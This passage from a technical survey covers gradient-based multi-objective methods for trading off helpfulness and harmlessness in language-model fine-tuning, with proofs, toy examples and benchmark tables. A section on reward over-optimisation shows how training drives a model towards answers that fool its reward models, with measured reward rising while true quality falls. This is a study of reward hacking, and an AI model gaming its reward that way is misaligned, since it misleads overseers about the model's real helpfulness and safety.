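A half-space constraint allows any update that does not raise the harmlessness loss to first order. Among these updates, it picks the one closest to the helpfulness gradient:

$$\min_d \; \|d - g_1\|^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad g_2 \cdot d \ge 0 .$$

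The solution is $g_1$ if the gradients don't conflict, and otherwise $g_1$ minus its component along $g_2$, the same projection PCGrad applies to each gradient in turn. Because a half-space is unbounded, a small harmlessness gradient no longer guarantees a small update.

Starting the previous example at $(0, 5)$ shows the difference. The harmlessness gradient is zero there, so the first step is unconstrained and moves $x$ to 0.02 when $\eta = 0.01$. After that, the projection removes all movement in $x$, and $y$ falls to zero. The helpfulness loss drops from 26 to 0.96, while the harmlessness loss rises by only 0.0004.

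That rise comes from the curvature of the loss, which a first-order constraint does not see. It can accumulate over many steps, but it has a limit. If both losses are smooth with constant $\ell$ and $\eta \le 1/\ell$, each step lowers the helpfulness loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|d\|^2$ and raises the harmlessness loss by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell\eta^2\|d\|^2$. Over the whole run,

$$L_2(\theta_K) - L_2(\theta_0) \;\le\; \ell\eta\,\big(L_1(\theta_0) - L_1(\theta_K)\big).$$

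The factor $\ell\eta$ replaces the weight ratio $w_1/w_2$, and smaller steps reduce it. With DPO losses and $\eta = 0.01/\ell$, the total rise is at most 0.007, compared with 2.77 for the weighted sum. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this bound with an extra term for gradient noise.

The half-space asks for no *improvement* in harmlessness, however. When the constraint binds, the harmlessness loss stays level to first order, and when $g_1$ is zero, training stops even if harmlessness could still improve. Dynamic-barrier gradient descent fixes this by raising the floor. Gong, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization*, a paper that also circulates as *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent*, require $g_2 \cdot d \ge B(\theta)$,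 where the barrier $B$ changes during training. As *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) explains, "barrier" here means this lower bound on the inner product, not a barrier function added to the loss. The update is

$$d = g_1 + \mu\, g_2, \qquad \mu = \max\left(0,\; \frac{B - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\right).$$

One choice is $B = b\,\|g_2\|^2$ with $b > 0$. It puts harmlessness first and improves helpfulness only as far as it can while harmlessness still improves at the required rate or faster. This is called lexicographic optimisation. The table compares the rules on the toy gradients. A negative rate means the loss rises.

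| Rule | Update | Helpfulness loss falls at | Harmlessness loss falls at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness gradient only | (−1, 1) | −4 | 2 |
| Ball around $g_2$, $c = 0.5$ | (−0.29, 1) | −1.17 | 1.29 |
| Ball around $g_2$, $c = 0.8$ | (0.13, 1) | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Half-space | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| Dynamic barrier, $b = 1$ | (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |

The barrier update lowers the harmlessness loss as fast as gradient descent on that loss alone, and it also improves helpfulness. Part of this advantage comes from its longer step.

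The other choice is to cap the harmlessness loss at $\tau$. With $B = a(L_2 - \tau)$ and $a > 0$, the barrier is positive when the loss is above $\tau$ and negative when it is below. If $a = 1$ and the loss is at its DPO starting value of 0.693, a cap of 0.5 requires harmlessness to improve at a rate of at least 0.19. A cap of 1 lets the loss rise at a rate of up to 0.31, which allows helpfulness to improve more. On the oppositely labelled pair, a cap of 1 takes the model to a margin of about 0.54 in favour of complying. Here too the developer chooses the trade-off, but by setting an acceptable loss instead of a weight.

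Gong and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, any excess of the harmlessness loss over its cap never grows, and the helpfulness loss never rises once the model meets the cap. Their proof does not require convexity. But to show that training reaches the cap, they assume that the harmlessness loss has no stationary points above it. This assumption could fail for a neural network, and training could then get stuck with the harmlessness loss above the cap.

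The formula for $\mu$ also divides by $\|g_2\|^2$, so small errors in the gradients matter most when harmlessness training is nearly complete. *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2026) adds a positive constant to the denominator to keep the multiplier from growing too large.

### Projecting gradients during fine-tuning

Several recent methods apply these constraints when a customer fine-tunes a chat model that has already had safety training. The customer's task replaces helpfulness as an objective, and the new data could make the model stop refusing harmful requests.

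*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeGrad, which projects the task gradient orthogonally to the safety gradient when the two conflict, then adds the safety gradient with weight $\rho$. During a conflict, this is the same as the dynamic-barrier update with $b = \rho$. The reference is the original model, and the safety loss is the KL divergence between it and the current model on harmful prompts, so SafeGrad opposes drift where it is most dangerous.

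Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful, plus 100 trusted safety examples. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 11.7% with the best competing defence and 4.0% with SafeGrad. Classification accuracy was 94.3% without a defence and 93.7% with SafeGrad.

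The choice of safety loss mattered a good deal. With 20% harmful data, replacing the KL loss with ordinary training on refusals raised the unsafe rate from 4.4% to 11.7%. With only ten safety examples, the same replacement raised it from 4.6% to 31.5%. The full method used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues compute their safety gradient from a single example, a refusal to the question "How can I bypass safety checks?" Their method, SPF, changes the task gradient only when it conflicts with the safety gradient. For each weight matrix, it then removes the safety gradient's main directions from the task gradient. They trained three models for five epochs on 100 harmful examples and measured the share of malicious requests that each model answered.

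| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% |

SPF kept each model about as safe or unsafe as it had been, as a constraint against getting worse should. When trained on mathematics data, Llama solved 84.7% of problems with SPF and 84.9% without it. These results are stronger than the theory behind them, because the drift bound assumes that the update is orthogonal to the true safety gradient. Ten directions hold only 85% to 90% of the squared length of the measured safety gradients, and one refusal is a narrow sample of safe behaviour.

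*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles with OGPSA, a method that trains for safety while protecting general ability. OGPSA computes gradients on small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness data, then removes from the safety gradient its component in the subspace those gradients span. Unlike a half-space constraint, this also removes components that would have improved general ability. The table gives scores in per cent for DPO training on safety data, and higher is better for every score.

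| Model and training | Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 63.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| DPO | 63.6 | 63.2 | 1.6 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 72.6 | 63.4 | 3.4 |

On Llama, OGPSA scored 12 points lower on safety but kept most of the model's ability to follow instructions. On Qwen, it did better on all three tests. The projection alone does not predict the safety gain on Qwen, because to first order, removing part of a gradient can only slow the decrease in that gradient's own loss.

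OGPSA also directly tests whether protection lasts as the parameters change. On Qwen, recomputing the protected directions every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.4%. Computing them only once, at the start, gave 1.5%, no better than DPO without projection. Sun and colleagues therefore describe their guarantee as local to the current parameters and the chosen reference losses.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a layer's inputs to give protection that holds beyond first order. If the columns of $K$ are recorded inputs to a layer with weights $W$, and the change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then $(W + \Delta)K = WK$, so the layer's outputs on those inputs stay fixed however large $\Delta$ is. Its outputs can still change on inputs outside the span of the recorded ones.

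### Limits on harm and limits on distance

Safe RLHF limits harmfulness itself instead of its gradient. Dai and colleagues first state the ideal constraint, that every answer the model might give has a cost of at most zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe. Reinforcement learning can't readily enforce that, so they constrain the average:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d_0 \le 0 ,$$

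where $C$ is the cost model's score and $d_0$ adjusts how strict the limit is. An average can hide rare disasters. If 90% of answers have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 10, the expected cost is −0.8, and the model passes when $d_0 = 0$.

A Lagrange multiplier $\mu \ge 0$ turns the constraint into a penalty, and training alternates between the model and the multiplier:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\mu \ge 0} \; \Big[ -\mathbb{E}[r] + \mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d_0\big) \Big].$$

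While the model's harmfulness is above the limit, $\mu$ rises and gives harmlessness more weight. When harmfulness is below the limit, $\mu$ falls. Training therefore gives up helpfulness until the constraint holds, however much helpfulness is lost for each gain in harmlessness. The dynamic barrier computes its multiplier from the current gradients at each step, whereas $\mu$ builds up from past violations and can lag behind changes in the model.

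Gong and colleagues object that such methods can fail on non-convex problems even with the correct multiplier. Their example minimises $|\theta - 1|^\alpha$ subject to $|\theta|^\alpha \le b^\alpha$, with $0 < b < 1$. The solution is always $\theta = b$, but for $\alpha < 1$ this point is a local *maximum* of the penalised loss, so gradient descent moves away from it. The objection is weaker for Safe RLHF than for a general neural-network loss. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the probabilities of the answers, so the problem would be convex if training could adjust those probabilities freely. It is still non-convex in the parameters that training adjusts.

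The KL penalty does bound drift from the reference model. The reference model has zero divergence from itself, so any model that scores at least as well on the penalised objective must satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta} .$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the average divergence is at most 10. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a KL penalty with coefficient 0.001 to a method that also constrains gradients. By the same calculation, that coefficient would allow a divergence of up to 1,000.

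However, the penalty does not determine which objective gets worse. Suppose the reference model refuses a borderline request half the time. Moving to either 80% or 20% refusals gives a KL divergence of 0.19, so the penalty is the same.

Averaging over prompts weakens the protection further. Suppose 1% of training prompts are dangerous, and the reference model refuses them 99% of the time. A model that complied with them 99% of the time but otherwise matched the reference would have an average divergence of only 0.045. SafeGrad avoids this dilution by computing the divergence on safety prompts alone and giving it its own gradient.

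## What noise and non-convexity do to the guarantees

The guarantees for MGDA and CAGrad assume exact gradients, which require a pass through the whole dataset at every step. Language-model training estimates each gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. This sampling makes the updates noisy, but they are still correct on average with a fixed weighted sum, whereas with MGDA they are not.

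### Why sampling biases MGDA

Let $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ be the mini-batch gradients. Each is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the batches training might draw equals the true gradient. A weighted sum with fixed weights keeps this property:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_1 \hat g_1 + w_2 \hat g_2] = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 = g_0 .$$

MGDA computes its weights from the same noisy gradients it then combines. Choosing the shortest combination is non-linear, so averaging the updates computed from noisy gradients gives a different result from computing one update from the average gradients.

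One parameter is enough to show the effect. Suppose the helpfulness loss has slope 1 and the harmlessness loss has slope −0.5. The slopes have opposite signs, so the point is Pareto-stationary and exact MGDA does not update the parameter. Now add independent noise of +1 or −1 to each slope.

| Noisy helpfulness slope | Noisy harmlessness slope | MGDA update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
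| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average update is 0.125, which improves helpfulness and worsens harmlessness. The exact method's update would be 0. Fixed weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which cancel the true slopes, also give an average update of 0 over the same four cases.

Over a whole run, this bias can determine the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the earlier example with $L_1 = \tfrac12\theta^2$ and $L_2 = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, exact MGDA stops wherever it enters the interval from 0 to 1. With noise of ±1 on both gradients, the average update inside that interval is $(2\theta - 1)/4$, which pulls $\theta$ towards $\tfrac12$. If the noise on the harmlessness gradient is ±2 instead, the average update is $\theta/2$, and training drifts to $\theta = 0$, the best point for helpfulness and the worst Pareto-optimal point for harmlessness.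 Using a quarter as many harmlessness pairs in each batch would double the noise on the harmlessness gradient.

CAGrad has a similar problem, because it measures its correction radius from the noisy reference gradient. In the earlier example with slopes 1 and −0.5, reference weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make the true reference gradient zero. With one parameter, CAGrad multiplies the reference step by $1+c$ when the noisy slopes have the same sign and by $1-c$ when they conflict. For noise of ±0.75, the average update is $c/2$, or 0.2 at $c = 0.4$, so on average training moves away from a point that exactly matches the developer's weights.

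Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022) observed such failures in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, using the two-parameter test problem from the CAGrad paper. MGDA with exact gradients reached the Pareto front from every starting point. When they added zero-mean Gaussian noise to each gradient, MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad ended at dominated points for some starting points.

### Growing the batches

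Noise in a mini-batch gradient shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In the one-parameter example, noise below 0.5 could not flip the sign of either slope, so the bias would vanish. Liu and Vicente's stochastic multi-gradient method (SMG), from *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019), relies on this by running MGDA on mini-batch gradients and enlarging the batch at every step.

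Their convergence proof covers only convex losses, as the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes. The proof also assumes that MGDA's weights change at most in proportion to the change in the gradients, which is false in general.

Huang and Chen work out how sensitive the update is to errors in the gradients. The shortest combination of the gradients (0.99, 0.0995) and (1, 0) is the first gradient, so that is the update. Changing the first gradient by 0.01, to (1, 0.0995), makes the second gradient the shortest combination and moves the update by 0.1. In the worst case, when the two gradients nearly coincide, an error of size $\delta$ in the gradients shifts the update by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\delta$. If they are well separated, the shift is proportional to $\delta$.

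### Averaging the gradients over time

Fernando and colleagues wanted a method that worked with fixed batches and non-convex losses. Their algorithm, MoCo, keeps a running average of each objective's gradient:

$$y_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\, y_i + \beta\, \hat g_i .$$

Here $\beta$ is the averaging rate, not DPO's KL coefficient. At each step, MoCo moves the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ slightly towards the values that give the shortest combination of $y_1$ and $y_2$, then updates the model with $\lambda_1 y_1 + \lambda_2 y_2$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the parameter hardly moves, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 0.23. In the one-parameter example, both averaged slopes then usually have the right sign.

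For a model with 7 billion parameters, running averages of two gradients take up 56 GB of memory at 4 bytes per value. The averages also include gradients from earlier parameter settings, so the model has to change slowly enough for them to stay close to the current gradients.

The proof assumes bounded gradients and shows that the expected squared Pareto stationarity gap, averaged over $T$ steps, shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/12}$. Halving that bound takes 4,096 times as many steps. If the losses also stay bounded during training, the rate improves to $T^{-2/5}$, and to $T^{-1/2}$ under a stricter condition on any bias in the individual gradients.

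MoCo's experiments give only modest support for correcting the bias. On the ten simulated robot tasks, MoCo alone succeeded 75% of the time and CAGrad 83%. Adding tracked gradients to CAGrad raised its success rate to 86%, but the standard errors were 2 to 5 percentage points. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that a user cannot control which Pareto-stationary point MoCo reaches.

### Using independent batches

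Another remedy is to multiply gradient estimates from two independent batches, which requires no running average of the gradients. An algorithm that improves the weights gradually uses inner products such as $g_1 \cdot g_1$ and $g_1 \cdot g_2$. Squaring a single noisy gradient overestimates its squared length on average. In the one-parameter example, $g_1^2 = 1$, but $\hat g_1^2$ is either 4 or 0, with an average of 2. The product of two independent estimates has the correct average of 1.

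In this example, the overestimated squares raise the helpfulness weight from 1/3 to about 0.41, so the average update is 0.12 instead of zero.

MoDo, the method in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023), uses this double sampling and updates the weights with one small step per model update. SDMGrad, whose penalty pulls the update towards a reference gradient, draws two batches for the weights and a third for the model. Both proofs assume bounded gradients but not bounded losses, and give a squared gap of order $T^{-1/2}$ with fixed batch sizes.

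These rates don't require the update to stay close to MGDA's direction. When Xiao and colleagues add this requirement, SDMGrad needs on the order of $T^2$ weight steps for every model step. Reducing the bound on the squared gap by a factor of ten then takes about a million times as much data, compared with a hundred times without it.

In MoDo's experiments, a larger learning rate for the weights brought the update closer to MGDA's direction but worsened both the optimisation error and the error on new data. With a learning rate of zero, the weights stay fixed and the method becomes ordinary training on a weighted sum. Stochastic gradient descent on a smooth weighted sum already achieves the $T^{-1/2}$ rate for $\|g_0\|^2$, and the Pareto stationarity gap is at most $\|g_0\|$. The faster rates proved for MoCo, MoDo and SDMGrad therefore only match the rate for a fixed weighted sum.

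### Two proofs from July 2026

*Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (Chen, 2026) proves a faster rate for SMG without assuming convexity or bounded gradients. The previous analysis compared the noisy MGDA direction with the exact one, which introduced the square-root sensitivity. Chen compares only their lengths. If the gradients change by a small amount, the length of the shortest combination changes by at most that amount. In the example above, the length changed only from 0.995 to 1.

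The proof is short. Let $e_i = \hat g_i - g_i$ be the error in gradient $i$, and $\hat v$ the shortest combination of the noisy gradients. MGDA's basic inequality holds for the noisy gradients, so $\hat g_i \cdot \hat v \ge \|\hat v\|^2$, and therefore

$$g_i \cdot \hat v \;\ge\; \|\hat v\|^2 - e_i \cdot \hat v \;\ge\; \tfrac12\|\hat v\|^2 - \tfrac12\|e_i\|^2 .$$

With $\eta \le 1/(2\ell)$, smoothness turns this into a bound on the change in the loss:

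$$L_i(\theta - \eta\hat v) \;\le\; L_i(\theta) - \tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\hat v\|^2 + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\|e_i\|^2 .$$

The noise enters only through its square, which has an average of at most $\sigma^2/n$ for a batch of size $n$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance from a single example. Replacing $\|\hat v\|$ with the true gap $\mathcal{G}$ adds another error of the same order. For two objectives and a fixed batch size, summing over $T$ steps gives

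$$\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{G}(\theta_k)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{8\,\big(L_i(\theta_0) - L_i^{\min}\big)}{\eta T} + \frac{8\sigma^2}{n} .$$

More training reduces the first term but not the second. If the batch grows in proportion to the step number, the second term also shrinks, and the total falls as $1/T$ apart from a logarithmic factor.

Linearly growing batches improve on MoDo's rate per step but not per example. They use about $T^2/2$ examples in $T$ steps, so the squared gap shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples, as it does for MoDo. In the earlier DPO illustration with $\ell = 1$, $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = \tfrac12$ and a starting batch of one example, guaranteeing an average squared gap of $0.01^2$ takes about 1.3 million steps and 870 billion examples. Exact MGDA needed about 14,000 steps to guarantee a gap of 0.01 at some step, or about 5 billion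 examples on a dataset the size of BeaverTails. On a finite dataset, exact gradients can therefore need fewer examples for the worst-case guarantee.

Another result in the paper may be more useful in practice. For a version of MoCo that computes the shortest combination exactly at every step, it gives a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ with fixed batches and without assuming bounded gradients or losses.

Chen got the strategy for the main proof from ChatGPT by accident, after asking it to write solutions to a graduate homework sheet and expecting the known, slower rate. Chen then verified, corrected and reorganised the argument and takes responsibility for it. An earlier question on the sheet had given a strong hint by asking for a proof that the length of MGDA's direction changes smoothly. In a sample of six students' submissions, two used the same approach, both with help from language models, and one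 of those two correctly proved the same rate as Chen. Chen also notes that steps in a 2018 proof by Svaiter already imply the key inequality about lengths.

Huang and Chen use the same inequality to analyse a new method, MoRe. It applies MGDA when the two noisy gradients differ enough and switches to fixed weights when they nearly coincide, where the update is most sensitive. With growing batches, its squared gap also falls as $1/T$, up to a logarithmic factor. On an image-classification benchmark with four visual styles, MoRe did 1.94% worse on average than separate networks, compared with 2.24% for MoDo and 4.42% for SMG. The standard deviations for MoRe and MoDo were 0.69 and 0.48 points, so it is uncertain which of the two is better. With fixed batches, MoRe did 3.07% worse than separate networks.

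| Method | Batch size | Main assumptions beyond smoothness | Rate for the squared gap | Extra steps to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMG, original proof | Growing | Convex losses, stable weights | None for non-convex losses | – |
| MoCo | Fixed | Bounded gradients | $T^{-1/12}$ | × 4,096 |
| MoCo | Fixed | Bounded gradients and losses | $T^{-2/5}$ to $T^{-1/2}$ | × 5.7 to × 4 |
| MoDo, SDMGrad | Fixed | Bounded gradients | $T^{-1/2}$ | × 4 |
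| MoCo, exact combination | Fixed | Bounded noise variance | $T^{-1/2}$ | × 4 |
| SMG (2026 proof), MoRe | Growing | Bounded noise variance | $1/T$, up to a logarithm | About × 2 |

Published comparisons of these rates don't always agree. Chen's table lists MoRe at $T^{-1/2}$, although the MoRe paper proves $1/T$. The two July papers also give different rates for MoCo and MoDo, and for MoCo they cite theorems with different assumptions. *PSMGD* (2024) warns that papers in this area use slightly different measures of convergence.

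### What "converges" means here

These theorems bound an average over the steps of a run and over the random choice of batches. At least one step is as good as the average, but finding it would require computing exact gradients throughout the run. The theorem for Chen's version of SMG doesn't cover the final step, so the method returns the parameters from a randomly chosen one. MoRe returns the final parameters, although its theorem doesn't cover them either. Most developers also keep the last checkpoint or pick one by its test scores.

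A single run can have a larger squared gap than the expected value. If the expected squared gap at the returned step is 0.0001, there is up to a 10% chance that a given run's squared gap exceeds 0.001, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.03. The two July papers also bound the gap on the training data, so their bounds don't show that the model is close to Pareto-stationary on new prompts.

Non-convexity limits the result further, because a model with a zero gap can still be poor, as in the earlier two-valley example. Noise can help at some points in that example. Exact MGDA gets stuck at $t = 0.3$, near the top of the hump, whereas noise of ±1 makes it take random steps about half the time until it slides into one of the valleys. Escaping the worse valley is much harder, since small noisy steps would have to raise both losses by more than 0.5.

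### Premises that language-model training breaks

The proofs cover plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size, which changes the direction of the update. Suppose the exact gradients are $g_1 = (4,0)$ for the helpfulness loss and $g_2 = (-2,1)$ for the harmlessness loss. MGDA combines them into about $(0.11, 0.65)$, and a step against this vector lowers both losses at a rate of 0.43. Adam's first step keeps little more than the sign of each entry, so it goes against $(1,1)$ instead. The helpfulness loss then falls at rate 4, but the harmlessness loss rises at rate 1.

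If Adam's scaling factors stay positive and bounded, a zero MGDA update still gives a zero step once the momentum has decayed to zero. However, Adam breaks the descent inequality that the convergence proofs use. One repair is to apply the scaling before choosing the weights. For a fixed positive diagonal matrix $D$, choosing the combination $v$ that minimises $v^\top D v$ ensures $g_i \cdot Dv \ge v^\top D v$ for both losses, so $-Dv$ is a common descent direction. But Adam's $D$ depends on past updates, so a full proof would have to account for its changes.

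According to Zhang and colleagues, bounded gradients are as doubtful an assumption for transformers as standard smoothness. Their proof for stochastic MGDA with double sampling assumes neither, and shows that the method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples to reach a gap of $\epsilon$, the same order as MoDo. If every step must also stay within $\epsilon$ of MGDA's direction, the number of samples rises to the order of $1/\epsilon^{17}$. A bounded loss is a separate assumption, and a DPO loss doesn't automatically satisfy it, because the loss on a preference pair grows without limit as the pair's margin becomes more negative.

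DPO satisfies the premise of a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the answers it trains on, so the data change with the parameters. Policy gradients are unbiased if the answers come from the current model, but many algorithms reuse a batch for several updates, and the model changes after the first. Growing batches would also require generating more and more answers per step, which Fernando and colleagues consider potentially infeasible. Xiao and colleagues dropped double sampling in their reinforcement-learning experiments because it would have required running every episode twice, so those experiments did not test the algorithm that their theorem describes.

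### Label errors move the target

Sampling noise shrinks as training uses more examples, but wrong labels remain even in the full dataset, so even exact gradients lead to the wrong Pareto set.

Suppose one answer complies with a dangerous request and another refuses, and careful judges would prefer the complying answer 90% of the time for helpfulness and 10% of the time for harmlessness. Each DPO loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)$ equals the corresponding preference rate, with $m$ the margin in favour of complying. The best margin is therefore 2.20 for helpfulness and −2.20 for harmlessness, and every margin between them is Pareto-optimal. If annotators reverse 20% of the harmlessness labels at random, the complying answer is preferred in 26% of those labels, and the best margin for harmlessness becomes −1.05. Models with margins between −2.20 and −1.05 then fall outside the Pareto set, even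 though they are Pareto-optimal under the correct labels. The margin that minimizes the equally weighted sum of the two losses moves from 0 to 0.32, which favours complying.

Random label flips usually weaken a preference without reversing it. Shared mistakes are worse, because when most annotators get a label wrong, training favours the wrong answer, and adding more annotators doesn't help. If every question had one right answer and annotators erred independently, the low agreement among BeaverTails annotators would imply error rates of about 25% for helpfulness and 27% for harmlessness. These estimates are rough and probably too high, since some of the disagreement must reflect real differences of opinion.

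### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model adds its own errors, and training steers the language model towards them. If the reward model overrates a few rare answers, reinforcement learning makes those answers more common. The measured reward keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

Suppose the reference model gives ordinary answers 89% of the time, good answers 10% of the time, and answers that fool the reward model 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the reward model's score as $r$. A smaller $\beta$ allows more optimisation.

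| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Average measured reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 1.93 | −0.87 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Moderate optimisation improves the model, but at $\beta = 0.2$ the reward model wrongly gives high scores to nearly all the answers. No convergence theorem would rule this out, because each row is the exact optimum of its own penalised objective.

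If both reward models overrate the same answers, such as confident replies that add a safety warning to harmful advice, MGDA can raise both measured rewards at every step while true helpfulness and harmlessness fall. The final model could then be Pareto-optimal for the two reward models, yet less helpful and more harmful than the reference model.

Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation in 2022 by splitting their preference data in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained the language model against one and used the other only to score it. The two scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the scoring-only model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both halves share, so it probably understates the problem.

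Fresh labels can correct some of these errors, because annotators then judge the current model's answers. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and language models about once a week with new human feedback. Dai and colleagues ran Safe RLHF for three rounds and refitted the reward and cost models in each. Each update also changes the two objectives, so a convergence guarantee for one round does not apply to the next.

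## Algorithms tested on language models

Researchers have adapted MGDA and CAGrad into several algorithms for fine-tuning language models. Some train against reward models with reinforcement learning, and others train directly on preference pairs with DPO. Most come with theorems, but the algorithm tested usually differs from the one in the theorem, so the evidence for these methods has to come mostly from experiments.

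### Normalised gradients

GAPO, the method of Li and colleagues, applies MGDA to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the probabilities of the model's answers. One PPO loss uses the helpfulness reward model and the other uses the harmlessness one. Before looking for the shortest convex combination, GAPO divides each gradient by a power of its own length:

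$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2 .$$

The paper proves that the resulting update is a common descent direction unless the model is already Pareto-stationary, and that, with very small steps, the two losses fall at rates proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$. The loss with the longer gradient therefore falls faster, whereas MGDA lowers both at the same rate.

With two objectives, both versions reduce to simpler rules. The paper doesn't point this out, but it takes only a short calculation. At $p = 1$ the update is the bisecting one described earlier, with equal weights at every step. At $p = 2$, if the gradients conflict, the update is a positive multiple of

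$$\left(1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\right) g_1 + \left(1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\right) g_2 ,$$

which is PCGrad's update. For the toy gradients $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, both methods move against $(2,3)$. They differ in step length, because GAPO's update at $p = 2$ doubles in length when both gradients halve.

According to its abstract, GAPO converges towards a Pareto-optimal solution, but the theorems cover only a single step with exact gradients and don't establish convergence. Even a convergence proof of the usual kind would only show convergence to Pareto-stationary points.

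Li and colleagues also used the gradients of the last layer in place of full gradients, because storing a full gradient for each objective takes a lot of memory in a model with 7 billion parameters. A common descent direction for the last layer may not be one for the whole model. As a constructed example, suppose the last layer has one parameter and the other layers have one between them. Let the full gradients be $(1, 4)$ for helpfulness and $(1, -1)$ for harmlessness, with the last layer first. The last-layer gradients are identical, so both objectives get equal weight. Applying those weights to the whole model gives the update $(1, 1.5)$, which lowers the helpfulness loss at rate 7 but raises the harmlessness loss at rate 0.5.

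Two formulas in the paper's appendix also disagree with the main text. One applies the weights to the original losses instead of the normalised gradients. At $p = 1$ the weights are always one half, so that version would be ordinary training on the equally weighted sum of the losses. The other gives the KL term in the harmlessness reward the wrong sign, which would reward the model for moving away from the reference model. Both are probably mistakes in the write-up, but the formulas alone aren't enough to tell what the code did.

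### Scores from the training rewards

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and scored the resulting models on held-out prompts from that dataset and from HH-RLHF. They compared GAPO with the two specialists, Safe RLHF (which limits average harmfulness), plain MGDA, and Fast RL (which adjusts the weights on the two rewards during training). Higher is better in every column.

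| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful | Harmless | Share of answers harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% | 12.37 | 8.54 |
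| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both objectives and both datasets, so MGDA's model is dominated on these scores. This fits the earlier worry that MGDA stalls when one gradient is small, though MGDA may simply have needed more training. At $p = 1$, GAPO's gain on PKU-SafeRLHF is almost entirely in harmlessness. The scores leave out the KL penalty used in training, so a method can score higher by moving further from the reference model.

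Safe RLHF hardly improved harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that Mistral already came close to meeting the safety limit, so the weight on harmlessness soon fell. Safe RLHF is meant to work this way, and a stricter limit might have given a different result.

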